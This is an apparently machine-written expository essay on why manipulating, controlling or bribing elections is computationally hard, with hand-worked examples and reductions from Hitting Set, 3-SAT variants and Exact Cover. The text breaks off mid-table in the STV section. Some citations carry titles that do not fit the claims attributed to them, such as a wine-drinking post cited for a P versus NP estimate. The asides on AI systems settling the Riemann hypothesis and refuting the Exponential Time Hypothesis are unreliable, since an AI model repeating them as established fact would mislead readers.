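# Why manipulating elections is NP-hard: the search over sets of candidates, and when fixed targets remove it

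## Elections, attacks on them, and what NP-hardness says

Computational social choice is the study of voting as a problem for algorithms. One of its oldest questions is how hard it is to plan an attack on an election, such as by working out which false ballot to cast, which candidate to keep off the list, or which voters to pay. For many voting rules the task is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that handles every case in a reasonable time. Researchers have argued since 1989 about whether this protects elections. In *The Geometry of Coalition Power*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) propose that the task is hard because attackers usually have to search through sets of candidates, and that it becomes easy when the votes themselves determine which candidates to target.

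### One set of ballots, several winners

An election consists of a set of candidates and a list of votes. A voting rule takes the votes and returns a winner, or several winners if there is a tie. In the standard model every vote ranks all the candidates from best to worst. Suppose that Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan are standing and that nine people vote:

- Four voters rank them Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan.
- Three voters rank them Cleo, Ben, Dan, Ada.
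- Two voters rank them Ben, Dan, Cleo, Ada.

Many common rules are *positional scoring rules*, which assign a fixed number of points to each place on the ballot and elect the candidate with the highest total. Under plurality, only first place earns a point. Under veto, every place except the last earns a point, so each voter in effect votes against one candidate. The Borda count with m candidates awards m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last. Under approval voting, voters instead mark as many candidates as they like. If everyone must mark exactly k, the rule is a scoring rule called k-approval. Copeland's rule compares candidates in pairs. A candidate wins a head-to-head contest if a majority ranks her above her opponent, and she earns one point for each win and half a point for each tie.

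The nine ballots give these totals, on the assumption that under approval each voter marks her first two choices:

| Rule | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Ada |
| Veto | 4 | 9 | 9 | 5 | Ben and Cleo tie |
| Approval | 4 | 9 | 3 | 2 | Ben |
| Borda | 12 | 20 | 15 | 7 | Ben |
| Copeland | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Ben |

Ben beats Ada 5–4, Cleo 6–3 and Dan 9–0. A candidate who beats every other one head to head is a *Condorcet winner*, and a Condorcet rule elects such a candidate whenever there is one. There may be none, since majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Plurality elects Ada even though she loses all three of her head-to-head contests.

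Single transferable vote (STV), also known as instant runoff, produces a third result. It removes the candidate with the fewest first places, passes those ballots to the next remaining name on each, and repeats. STV removes Dan first, because he has no first places, and then Ben, who has two. Ben's two ballots pass to Cleo because Dan is already out, and Cleo beats Ada 5–4.

Voting rules can also use scores to choose a committee. A *top-k* rule seats the k candidates with the highest totals, so a two-member committee chosen by Borda consists of Ben and Cleo. Ada has the higher total of the two candidates left out.

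### Manipulation, control and bribery

Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, sort attacks by who carries them out. In *manipulation*, voters misreport their own preferences. Ben's two supporters prefer Cleo to Ada, and under plurality they can make Cleo win 5–4 by both putting her first. The formal problem is to decide, given the honest votes and a named candidate, whether the manipulators can fill in their ballots so that this candidate wins. It assumes that they coordinate perfectly and know all the other votes, on the reasoning that an attack that is hard under such favorable conditions will also be hard under realistic ones. In a *weighted* election, each ballot counts as several votes, as when shareholders vote according to their holdings.

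In *control*, an organiser leaves the ballots alone and changes who stands or who votes. For example, many people believe Al Gore would have won the American presidential election of 2000 if Ralph Nader had not stood. Suppose an organiser of the nine-voter election wants Cleo to win under plurality and can remove candidates. Removing one rival is not enough. Without Ben, his two votes pass to Dan and Ada still wins. Removing Dan changes nothing, and without Ada, Ben wins 6–3. Removing two rivals works for two of the three possible pairs. Cleo beats Ada 5–4 without Ben and Dan, and beats Dan 7–2 without Ada and Ben. The organiser finds this by searching through sets of candidates. There are eight sets with three rivals and about a million with twenty.

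In *bribery*, an outsider pays voters to change their ballots, choosing both the voters and their new votes. In the basic version, the briber may rewrite a limited number of ballots. One is enough here, because if one of Ada's supporters switches to Cleo, Cleo leads 4–3. Other versions set a price for each voter, or for each swap of two neighbouring names in a ranking.

All of these attacks are *constructive*, because they aim to make a given candidate win. A *destructive* attack aims only to stop a given candidate from winning, which can take fewer changes. An organiser who wants Ada to lose but may not delete her need only delete Cleo. Cleo's three votes then go to Ben, who beats Ada 5–4.

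### Why hardness looked like good news

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no acceptable voting rule removes every incentive to lie. Conitzer and Walsh state the theorem carefully in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. If a rule always names a single winner from three or more candidates and lets people rank them in any order, then either one fixed voter always gets her first choice, or some candidate can never win, or in some elections a voter does better by misreporting her preferences. The theorem requires at least three candidates because with two, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie.

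Conitzer and Walsh are not very hopeful about ways around the theorem that don't involve computing. If all voters place the candidates on the same line, say from left to right, and like them less the further they are to either side of their favourite, then a rule that elects the median voter's favourite cannot be manipulated. But nobody can make voters' preferences fit this pattern. Adding randomness to the rule helps only a little, because Gibbard later showed that the randomised rules immune to lying are all mixtures of rules in which at most one ballot counts and rules in which at most two candidates can win.

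Manipulation can do harm even when everyone can do it. Faliszewski and Procaccia tell a story of 209 voters who use Borda to choose among three options. Two of the options are popular, and the supporters of each rank the other last and the unpopular third option second. The third option, which only seven voters wanted, wins with 216 points against 208 and 203.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, accepted that successful lies exist and proposed making them hard to find. They wanted a voting rule to be "easy to use but hard to abuse", like a cipher that only its intended readers can read quickly. Their example was a variant of Copeland's rule, close to one that chess federations use, which breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each candidate has beaten. Counting the votes under this rule is quick, but finding a winning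 lie is NP-hard. Some rules lack this protection, and the paper also gives a fast method by which a lone manipulator can manipulate plurality, Borda or plain Copeland.

### What the hardness amounts to

Computer scientists consider an algorithm fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Such an algorithm runs in *polynomial time*, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have one. With m = 60 candidates, an algorithm that takes m³ steps takes 216,000, while one that tries every set of candidates must check about 10¹⁸ sets.

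NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, illustrate this with Sudoku, where filling in the grid is slow but checking a completed one takes seconds. Manipulation is usually in NP too, because anyone given a manipulator's ballot can check that it wins by counting the votes. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), in Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a given list of 300 names is routine, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

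A *reduction* is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, to find 300 users who are all friends with each other, one can turn every friendship into a non-friendship and vice versa, then look for 300 users of whom no two are friends. A quick method for the second problem would therefore also solve the first, so the second is at least as hard. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. To prove that an attack on elections is NP-hard, one reduces a known NP-hard problem to the attack, not the other way round, by constructing candidates and votes so that the attack succeeds exactly when the original problem has a solution.

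If any NP-hard problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, every problem in NP would have one, and P would equal NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, as Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity, even though AI systems had by then settled several other famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP. Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in this at 96 per cent in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

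NP-hardness does not prove that an attack takes exponential time. For years many researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT (the standard problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form can be made true) needs time exponential in the number n of variables. The hypothesis is false, because Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. So far this does not help anyone rig an election. OpenAI published an algorithm that also achieves this, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it is still an exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

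A more practical limit is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case. An NP-hard problem has some difficult instances, but they may not be the ones that arise in practice. Faliszewski and Procaccia illustrate this with *Partition*, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums. Partition is NP-complete, yet a standard method solves it quickly as long as the numbers are not enormous. Bartholdi and colleagues conceded that real elections might be small or regular enough to manipulate easily. They replied that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness, since it guarantees that some elections are open to manipulation but does not establish how many. That seems a fair reply to the theorem, but it is a weak reason to trust a voting rule.

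### The beneficiary and the target set

Guo and colleagues explain why their own problem is tractable. They write that hardness results for manipulation "typically" come from a "need to search over exponentially many subsets of candidates to promote or demote". In their setting, the honest scores determine these targets, so the attackers do not have to choose them. This "eliminates the combinatorial branching that underlies hardness".

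"Target" can mean two things here. The *beneficiary* is the candidate whom a constructive attack must make win. The *target set* is the other candidates whom the attacker must add, delete, raise or lower to bring that about. When the organiser above worked for Cleo, Cleo was the beneficiary, and Ben and Dan together were a successful target set.

The classic problems already fix the beneficiary. In the 1989 paper, the input includes a "distinguished member c" of the set of candidates, and the question is whether c can win. Leaving the beneficiary open adds little work. Conitzer and Walsh point out that a voter can test each candidate in turn and keep the best one she can get elected, which multiplies the work by at most m, the number of candidates, rather than by 2^m, the number of sets of candidates. So fixing the target can make a hard problem easy only if it fixes the other candidates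 too. Guo and colleagues use "target" in both senses. They contrast their work with earlier studies of "targeted" manipulation, which fix a candidate or a committee in advance, and a few paragraphs later credit their fast algorithm to the fixed targets.

In a committee election the two notions merge, since the attackers may want several newcomers at once. Suppose a coalition wants to replace five members of a committee of ten, and twenty candidates are outside the committee. There are 15,504 ways to choose the newcomers and 252 ways to choose the members to remove, or nearly four million combinations. Guo and colleagues consider just one of them, the five strongest outsiders and the five weakest members by honest score, and call these sets canonical. If the coalition cannot raise those five outsiders above those five members, no other choice of five and five will work either. In the nine-voter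 Borda election, a coalition that wants to replace one of the two committee members should raise Ada and lower Cleo.

A problem can be easy even when there are very many sets to choose from. A shop may have an astronomical number of possible sets of ten items, but sorting the price list finds the ten cheapest. An *exchange argument* shows why this works. If a basket leaves out a cheaper item, swapping it in for a more expensive one lowers the total. Repeating the swap turns any basket into the ten cheapest items without ever raising the total. Reading a target set directly off the votes needs a similar argument to justify it. Where no such argument holds, the attacker may have to search through the possible sets.

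The claim therefore has two parts, and different evidence bears on each. The first is about what is "typically" true of hardness proofs, so one exception would not refute it. The second is easier to refute, because if an attack stays NP-hard when every candidate's role is fixed in advance, then hardness has another source that fixed targets do not remove. The passage offers little support for the first part beyond citations to three earlier works. One is the 1989 paper, which the authors elsewhere credit with hardness results for Borda and STV, but it contains neither result. It shows that Borda is easy for a single manipulator to manipulate, and Conitzer and Walsh record that the STV result came from Bartholdi and James Orlin in 1991.

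The claim also needs to specify sets *of candidates*, because every NP-hard problem has exponentially many possibilities of some sort, and a looser claim would be true of all of them and explain nothing. Attacks on elections can involve searching through at least three different things. The first is the possible sets of candidates, as when the organiser chooses which candidates to delete.

The second is a split of weights. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are the only candidates in a weighted veto election, and five manipulators with weights 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 want Cleo to win. Each of them will veto Ada or Ben. If each rival needs vetoes worth 15 to fall behind Cleo, the coalition must divide its weights into two equal halves, which is the Partition problem again. The only such division is 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4. The coalition doesn't have to choose which candidates to attack, but the number of ways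 to divide its members doubles with each added member.

The third is an arrangement of points. Suppose two more voters join the original nine under Borda, both working for Cleo. They rank her first, which takes her to 21. Ben already has 20 and can't gain a point without catching her, so both must put him last. Ada can take up to 8 more points and Dan up to 13, so those two can go in either order. The ballots are harder to fill in when there are many candidates and tighter limits, because every ballot gives out the same fixed set of scores and the manipulators have to distribute them so that no rival goes over its limit. With twenty candidates there are 19! ways to order the rivals on each ballot, about 10¹⁷, even though everyone knows from the start who has to win and who has to be held down.

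## Hardness proofs in which the organiser adds or deletes candidates

An organiser who adds or deletes candidates has to choose a set of them, so candidate control should be the best evidence for the claim by Guo and colleagues. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began the study of candidate control in 1992. They proved that under plurality it is NP-complete to decide whether an organiser can make a given candidate win by adding candidates, and that the same holds for deleting them. In *Anyone but Him*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005) used a single constructed election to prove several such results. Readers can work through a small version of it by hand.

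### Turning Hitting Set into an election

The proof starts from *Hitting Set*, a known NP-complete problem. Its input is a list of elements, a list of sets of those elements, and a number k. The question is whether we can choose at most k elements that hit every set, meaning that each set contains at least one chosen element.

Suppose Eve, Finn, Gus and Hana sit on three committees: Eve with Finn, Finn with Gus, and Gus with Hana. A manager wants to invite two of them to a meeting so that every committee has a member there. Eve and Gus will do, and so will Finn and Gus or Finn and Hana. Eve and Hana won't, because neither sits on the committee of Finn and Gus.

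The reduction turns each element into a potential candidate. Ada, who is ahead, and Cleo, the beneficiary, are already standing. The organiser may add any number of the four potential candidates. The table below lists the voters for m elements, n sets and a limit of k. Its last column gives the numbers for the committees, where m = 4, n = 3 and k = 2.

| Voters | Ranking | Number in general | Number here |
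|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's supporters | Ada, Cleo, the rest | 2(m − k) + 2n(k + 1) + 4 | 26 |
| Cleo's supporters | Cleo, Ada, the rest | 2n(k + 1) + 5 | 23 |
| A group for each committee | Its members, Ada, the rest | 2(k + 1) each | 6 each, 18 in all |
| A pair for each person | That person, Cleo, the rest | 2 each | 8 in all |

If none of the four stands, the committee groups vote for Ada and the pairs vote for Cleo, so Ada leads 44–31. Cleo loses two votes for each person the organiser adds, because that person's own pair no longer votes for Cleo. Ada loses six votes for each committee with a member in the race, so adding a second member of the same committee does not reduce her total further.

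| Added | Committees missed | Ada | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 44 | 31 |
| Finn | 1 | 32 | 29 |
| Eve and Hana | 1 | 32 | 27 |
| Eve and Gus | 0 | 26 | 27 |
| Eve, Finn and Gus | 0 | 26 | 25 |

The same arithmetic works for every instance. If the organiser adds a people and misses ℓ committees, Cleo's lead over Ada is

1 + 2(k − a) − 2(k + 1)ℓ.

When ℓ is zero, the lead is positive exactly when a is at most k. When ℓ is one or more, the lead is at most 1 + 2k − 2(k + 1) = −1, so Cleo loses however few candidates the organiser adds. The lead is always odd, so Cleo and Ada cannot tie. None of the added candidates can win, because each gets at most 2n(k + 1) + 2 votes (20 here) and Ada always gets more. Cleo therefore wins exactly when the added candidates hit every set and number at most k. An organiser with a fast method for finding such candidates could use it to solve Hitting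 Set.

All the difficulty here lies in choosing the target set, as the explanation by Guo and colleagues predicts. But the construction uses many voters, and *Elections with Few Voters* reports much more varied results when there are few.

### Why no candidate can be judged alone

Deletion makes the difficulty easier to see. Suppose all six candidates are standing, with Ada on 26 votes and Cleo on 23, and the organiser wants Cleo to overtake Ada by deleting two of the other four. Deleting any one of the four moves two votes to Cleo and none to Ada, because every committee still has a member on the ballot. The score becomes 26–25 whichever one is deleted, so the four are equally good choices when judged one at a time.

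Of the six pairs the organiser could delete, three give Cleo a 27–26 win and three leave her losing 27–32. Deleting Finn and Gus fails, for example, because the six voters who ranked those two above Ada then vote for Ada. First-place votes don't show which pairs will work. If each committee group ranks its members in the order given above, Eve, Finn and Gus have eight first places each and Hana has two. Yet of the three pairs that Eve, Finn and Gus can form, only deleting Eve and Gus makes Cleo win.

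The exchange argument from the shop fails here because deleting candidates transfers votes. A plurality ballot counts for the highest-ranked candidate still on it, so deleting a candidate passes each of her votes to that voter's next remaining choice, which depends on which other candidates have been deleted. In the shop, replacing an expensive item with a cheap one lowers the bill by the same amount whatever else is in the basket. But deleting Finn instead of Eve is harmless if the other deletion is Hana, and turns a win into a loss if the other deletion is Gus.

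*Coalition Tactics* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) gives an even starker example, from parliamentary elections in which each party's share of the seats follows its share of the votes. Each person in a group has a party, and some of these people are friends. For every pair of friends there is one voter, who ranks the two friends' parties first and the organiser's party third. The organiser's party begins with no votes and gains one only when both parties above it on a ballot have been deleted. Deleting any one rival therefore gains it nothing, so comparing single deletions doesn't help the organiser choose which party to delete first. Deleting k parties can gain it k(k − 1)/2 votes only if the k people are all friends with one another. If k = 300 and the organiser needs 44,850 votes, they have to solve the Facebook problem from the previous section.

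The problem is easy when votes don't transfer between candidates. A candidate's approval total and head-to-head results stay the same whoever else is standing, so under approval and Condorcet voting an organiser can quickly work out which rivals to delete.

Changing only how ties are treated isolates the effect of choosing among sets of candidates. Suppose the organiser divides the voters into two groups, each group holds a plurality election, and all the voters then vote in a final between the winners. If a tie for first place eliminates everyone in it, each group sends at most one candidate to the final. Few finals are then possible, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that goes through the ways to produce a favourable one. If everyone tied for first place advances, a whole set of candidates can reach the final, and the organiser's problem becomes NP-complete.

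In the committee election, the organiser can exploit this by putting just three voters in the first group: one Cleo supporter, one voter from Finn's pair and one from Gus's. Cleo, Finn and Gus tie with one vote each and all advance. Ada wins the other group, and Cleo beats her 27–26 in the final. The full proof adds dummy elements, which ensure that Ada comes first, or ties for first, in at least one group however the organiser divides the voters. The two versions have the same voting rule and give the organiser the same powers. They differ only in how many candidates can advance, so comparing them provides some of the best support for the idea that choosing among sets of candidates causes the hardness.

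The organiser may also have to search through sets of voters. Under plurality she can quickly work out which voters to add or delete, since each gives one vote to a known candidate. The pattern is reversed under approval voting, where deleting candidates is easy, but Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that making a given candidate win by adding or deleting voters is NP-complete. One ballot can approve several of the beneficiary's rivals, so the organiser needs a small set of ballots that together deal with every rival. This is also a search over subsets, but of voters, so the sentence by Guo and colleagues about "subsets of candidates" doesn't cover it.

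### Aiming only to stop the leader

Destructive attacks are often easier to plan than constructive ones. Under Condorcet voting, for instance, it is NP-complete to decide whether deleting a limited number of voters can make a given candidate win. To stop a Condorcet winner, the organiser only has to find the rival who comes closest to beating the winner and delete enough of the voters who prefer the winner to that rival. The organiser can check the rivals one at a time, without searching over sets of them.

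Under plurality, an organiser who adds or deletes candidates gains nothing by trying to make one candidate lose instead of making another win. Hemaspaandra and colleagues designed their election for this destructive problem. The organiser would accept any winner other than Ada, but Eve, Finn, Gus and Hana can never catch Ada. Only Cleo can overtake her, and the organiser still has to find a hitting set to make that happen. The same election proves that the destructive problem is NP-complete for adding candidates, for deleting them, and for two kinds of contest in which the organiser sends some of the candidates through a preliminary round.

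The destructive deletion problem forbids deleting Ada, since otherwise it would be trivial. But an organiser who wants Cleo to win can delete Ada, whose 26 supporters all rank Cleo second, and Cleo would then win easily. The committee election therefore doesn't prove that constructive deletion is hard. Such a proof needs a leader whom the organiser can't remove so easily, and recent work on approximation supplies one.

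### Deleting more candidates than necessary

NP-hardness concerns exact answers. An organiser might accept a set of deletions that works but is somewhat larger than necessary, and some NP-hard problems have fast methods guaranteed to come close to the best answer. Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, worked out when such guarantees exist for plurality, approval and Condorcet voting.

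The known guarantee for constructive deletion is nearly useless. Bui and colleagues call a rule *voiced* if a candidate who stands alone always wins, which is true of all three rules. Under a voiced rule, the organiser can always make the beneficiary win by deleting everybody else. By their measure, which is one plus the number of deletions, this is at most m times the best answer, where m is the number of candidates. However, the organiser would delete all of a hundred rivals even if deleting two were enough.

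The proof that doing much better is hard under plurality is a reduction from *Minimum k-Union*, the problem of choosing k sets from a list so that together they contain as few different elements as possible. With the three committees and k = 2, the best choice is two committees that share a member, such as Eve–Finn and Finn–Gus, which together contain three people. Eve–Finn and Gus–Hana together contain all four.

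The corresponding election has eight voters. Its candidates are Cleo, the four committee members and five buffer candidates:

- One voter for each committee ranks its members first and Cleo next.
- Three voters rank the five buffers first, all in the same order, and Cleo last.
- Two voters rank Cleo first.

The leading buffer has three votes and Cleo has two, so Cleo needs two more to win outright. A committee's vote goes to her only after the organiser has deleted all its members. Deleting Eve, Finn and Gus gives her two votes and she wins 4–3, but deleting Eve, Finn and Hana gives her only one and she ties. Deleting buffers doesn't help, because their three votes stay with a buffer until all five are gone, and deleting all four committee members takes fewer deletions. The smallest successful deletion is therefore the same size as the smallest union, so any method that approximates one within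 some factor approximates the other within the same factor.

Researchers don't expect a good method for the union problem. If the *Dense versus Random* conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor better than roughly the fourth root of the number of sets, or about ten for 10,000 sets. The conjecture is roughly that fast algorithms can't detect an unusually dense patch hidden in a random collection of sets. A weaker, logarithmic bound needs only the assumption that P differs from NP. Bui and colleagues also state the fourth-root bound for elections, where m is the number of candidates. However, the number of candidates in their construction depends on the number of elements, not the number of sets, so the fourth root is only a rough guide to elections. Even if the bound holds as stated, it is far below the factor of m that deleting everyone achieves.

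Unless P equals NP, no efficient approximation method can offer any guarantee for the other three versions of the problem under plurality (constructive adding, destructive adding and destructive deleting). Such a method must at least find a successful set whenever one exists, and even that is NP-hard here. The 75-voter election shows why for destructive deleting. Suppose the organiser may delete any number of candidates other than Ada. Deleting all four committee members gives Ada a 44–31 win, and deleting Cleo as well leaves Ada unopposed. The organiser succeeds only if the people she leaves standing are a hitting set of at most two, so removing the limit on deletions leaves the search as hard as before. Bui and colleagues proved this hardness result for deleting candidates. Brelsford had already proved the corresponding result for adding them, in 2007.

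### Political parties

Barr and colleagues study parliamentary elections in which an organiser wants a coalition of parties to reach a given share of the votes that count towards seats. In every version they study, adding or deleting parties either can't help the organiser or is NP-hard. For example, if every party that receives votes gets into parliament, the organiser can't raise the coalition's share by deleting coalition parties or adding opposition ones. Deleting opposition parties or adding coalition ones can raise it, but both problems are NP-hard.

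When there is an electoral threshold, the organiser can help their own party by adding opponents. Suppose a party needs 40 per cent of the vote to enter parliament. The organiser's party has 40 per cent and the main opposition party has 60 per cent, but a third of the opposition's voters would each switch to some small party if it stood. If the organiser adds enough small parties to attract all of these voters, the small parties take 20 per cent of the vote between them and win no seats. The organiser's party still has 40 per cent of the vote, but this is now half of the votes that count.

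The hard part is attracting all those voters with only k small parties. Barr and colleagues give each point of a network one small party and one fifth voter, who likes the parties at his own point and the neighbouring points. The organiser must choose k points so that every point is either chosen or next to a chosen one. This is the *Dominating Set* problem, a case of Hitting Set in which each set consists of a point and its neighbours.

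An organiser with m parties to choose from could try every set of k parties, but this takes roughly m^k trials, which is manageable for k = 2 but not for k = 20. Barr and colleagues prove that the hard versions are W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard, which is the standard evidence that no algorithm can take k out of the exponent of m. The problem may therefore remain impractical to solve even when the limit on the number of changes is small. The organiser can still choose in polynomial time which *voters* to add or delete, as under ordinary plurality.

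### City projects

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects a city should pay for. In *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control*, Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2026) treat projects as candidates and ask whether adding or deleting a limited number of them can get a given project funded or block it. Their purpose is benign, since the number of deletions a losing project needs measures how close it came to being funded.

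The most common rule goes through the projects from most to least approved and funds each one that still fits in the budget. Under this rule, deleting one project can make another lose its funding. Suppose the budget is 2, and three projects cost 1, 2 and 1, in order of popularity. The rule funds the first, skips the second because it no longer fits, and funds the third. Without the first project, the rule funds the second, which uses the whole budget and leaves nothing for the third.

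If all projects cost the same, the problem is easy, because any project ahead of the losing one can replace any other in a successful set of deletions. The organiser therefore needs to know only how many to delete. With arbitrary costs the problem is NP-complete, even with two voters. The proof uses *Exact Cover*, which asks for a selection of three-element sets that contains every element exactly once. Each set becomes a popular project whose cost, written in base 4, has a 1 in the places of its three elements and a 0 everywhere else. Every element belongs to exactly three sets, so the popular projects together cost 333…3, which is the whole budget. The organiser's project costs 111…1 and comes last in the order. Just ahead of it are rivals that cost one unit more, and there are too many of them to delete. To get her project funded, the organiser must free exactly 111…1, because freeing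 any more would fund a rival instead. With the deletions she is allowed, she can do this only by deleting the projects that correspond to an exact cover.

This hardness depends on very large numbers. An instance with 99 elements needs a budget of about 10⁶⁰. Faliszewski and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for costs of a realistic size. It goes through the projects in order and records, for each amount of money that could remain, the fewest deletions that would leave that amount. There are still just as many sets of projects to delete, but any two that leave the same amount at the same stage are interchangeable from then on, so the algorithm needs to keep only the smaller one.

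Phragmén and Equal Shares, two rules designed to share funding more fairly among groups of voters, do not allow this shortcut. Control by adding or deleting projects is NP-complete for both, even when every project costs the same. Under Phragmén's rule, each voter earns virtual money at a steady rate. When a project's supporters can afford it together, the rule funds it and resets their balances to zero. If the organiser deletes a popular project, its supporters keep their money and may soon be able to fund something else, much as a plurality ballot counts for the voter's next choice when the first is deleted.

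The hardness proof for getting a project funded relies on those leftover balances. Each set of an Exact Cover instance again has a popular project. Each element has its own group of voters, who support the three popular projects whose sets contain it, and each voter also supports a separate minor project. The organiser can delete two thirds of the popular projects, and the budget then covers the remaining third and one more project. If the remaining projects form an exact cover, the rule resets every group's balances early on, and the organiser's project is the next to become affordable. If the remaining projects miss an element, that element's voters have spent nothing, so one of their minor projects becomes affordable at the same moment as the organiser's project and wins the tie.

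## Hardness proofs in which one ballot encodes a set of candidates

A lone manipulator can only rank the candidates on her one ballot; she cannot add or delete any. Under some voting rules, though, choosing a ranking amounts to choosing a set of candidates, much as an organiser does when deciding whom to delete. Two early hardness proofs depend on this, one by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick in 1989 for the chess variant of Copeland's rule and one by Bartholdi and Orlin in 1991 for STV.

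### A tie-break from chess

The rule in the 1989 paper is *second-order Copeland*. When candidates tie for the most head-to-head wins, it adds up the wins of the opponents each of them beat and elects the tied candidate with the highest sum. Beating strong opponents therefore counts for more in a tie than beating weak ones.

Suppose two players finish a chess tournament with six wins each, and the tie is broken by adding up the wins of the opponents each player beat. The leader's total is 20 and the runner-up's is 17. Three of the opponents the runner-up beat are still playing. If all three win, he draws level with the leader.

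The proof turns this into a logic puzzle. It starts from *3,4-SAT*, a version of 3-SAT that Tovey had proved NP-complete in 1984. The input is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable, such as x, or its opposite, not-x. Every variable appears in exactly four clauses, and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The restriction to four appearances only simplifies the arithmetic, so a smaller formula is enough to show the method:

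- Clause 1: x or y or z
- Clause 2: not-x or not-y or z
- Clause 3: not-x or y or not-z

The election has a candidate for each clause, a candidate for each of the six literals, and Cleo, whom the manipulator wants to win. Each clause candidate has beaten the three literals in her clause and lost to the other literals. Cleo and the clause candidates are tied for the most wins, and Cleo leads each clause candidate by three points on the tie-break. Only three contests are undecided: x is tied with not-x, y with not-y, and z with not-z.

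The manipulator's ballot breaks all three ties, since whichever of the two literals she ranks higher wins. Each such win adds a point to the tie-break score of every clause candidate who has beaten that literal. A clause candidate catches Cleo only if all three of her literals win. There are eight ways to break the ties:

| Literals ranked higher | Clause 1 gains | Clause 2 gains | Clause 3 gains | Does Cleo win outright? |
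|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 3 | 1 | 1 | No |
| x, y, not-z | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| x, not-y, z | 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| x, not-y, not-z | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| not-x, y, z | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| not-x, y, not-z | 1 | 1 | 3 | No |
| not-x, not-y, z | 1 | 3 | 1 | No |
| not-x, not-y, not-z | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

We read a ballot as an answer to the puzzle by counting a literal as true if it *loses* its tie. Ranking x, y and z higher makes all three false, so clause 1 is false and its candidate catches up with Cleo. In general, a clause candidate falls short of Cleo exactly when at least one literal in the clause loses its tie, which makes the clause true. So Cleo wins outright exactly when the ballot makes every clause true.

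The manipulator can't choose a literal from each pair independently. Each of the six literals appears in at least one ballot that works and at least one that fails, so whether she should raise x or not-x depends on her choices for y and z. For a formula with n variables, she has 2^n sets of literals to choose from.

### Building the voters

The argument so far assumes particular head-to-head results, and the proof must construct ballots that produce them. Bartholdi and colleagues start with pairs of voters whose rankings are exact opposites, which leaves every head-to-head contest tied. To make one candidate beat another, they find a voter who ranks those two last, in the wrong order, and swap them. The swap decides that contest by two votes and doesn't change any other contest. The manipulator's one ballot can't overturn a two-vote lead, but it decides every contest that is still tied. No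 candidate is in more than one tied pair, so the manipulator can break each tie either way.

Literals that appear in more clauses have lost more contests, so the candidates who beat them would have lower tie-break scores without a correction. The proof corrects this by adding 30 filler candidates per clause, half of whom beat one more filler than the other half do. Each clause candidate has 26 fillers of her own and beats 13 of them, chosen to even out the scores. Cleo's score must not depend on the manipulator's ballot, so the proof has her either beat both literals in a pair or lose to both. Breaking the tie then always adds the same amount to her score. The proof turns a formula with 15 variables and 20 clauses into an election with 652 candidates and about 426,000 voters.

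The proof must also show that electing Cleo takes a lie, since the manipulator's honest ballot might elect her anyway. Bartholdi and colleagues therefore fix the manipulator's true preferences. She likes Cleo best, then the candidate for clause 1, then that clause's three literals. In the example, her honest ballot puts x, y and z above their opposites, so the candidate for clause 1 ties with Cleo and wins, because the rule breaks any remaining tie in that candidate's favour. The manipulator prefers only Cleo to this winner. To elect Cleo she has to lie, for instance by moving not-z above z, and deciding whether such a lie exists is as hard as solving the formula.

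The proof also applies to chess tournaments. Deciding whether any set of remaining results would give a particular player the title on tie-breaks is NP-complete, even if no player has more than one game left.

### Three names at the top of an STV ballot

STV transfers votes when it eliminates a candidate, though it has no second-order scores. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (Menton and Singh, 2011) goes through Bartholdi and Orlin's proof step by step, and *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2014) gives a close variant. Both proofs reduce from Exact Cover, with the size of the cover stated in the input. The hardness result for city projects also relies on Exact Cover.

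Suppose a firm has six jobs and three teams it could hire. Team 1 does jobs 1, 2 and 3, team 2 does jobs 3, 4 and 5, and team 3 does jobs 4, 5 and 6. The firm wants two teams that together do every job exactly once. Only teams 1 and 3 meet this requirement.

The matching election has 24 candidates and 735 honest voters. Cleo is again the beneficiary and Ada is her rival. Every honest voter who doesn't rank Cleo first prefers Ada to her. Cleo can therefore win only if STV eliminates Ada before any other candidate's votes transfer to Ada.

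| Candidates | First places | Where the votes go next |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 36 | Anywhere |
| Ada | 35 | Cleo |
| One for each job | 34 each | Ada, then Cleo |
| The quota candidate | 34 | Ada, then Cleo |
| A reserve for each team | 36 each | Ada, then Cleo |
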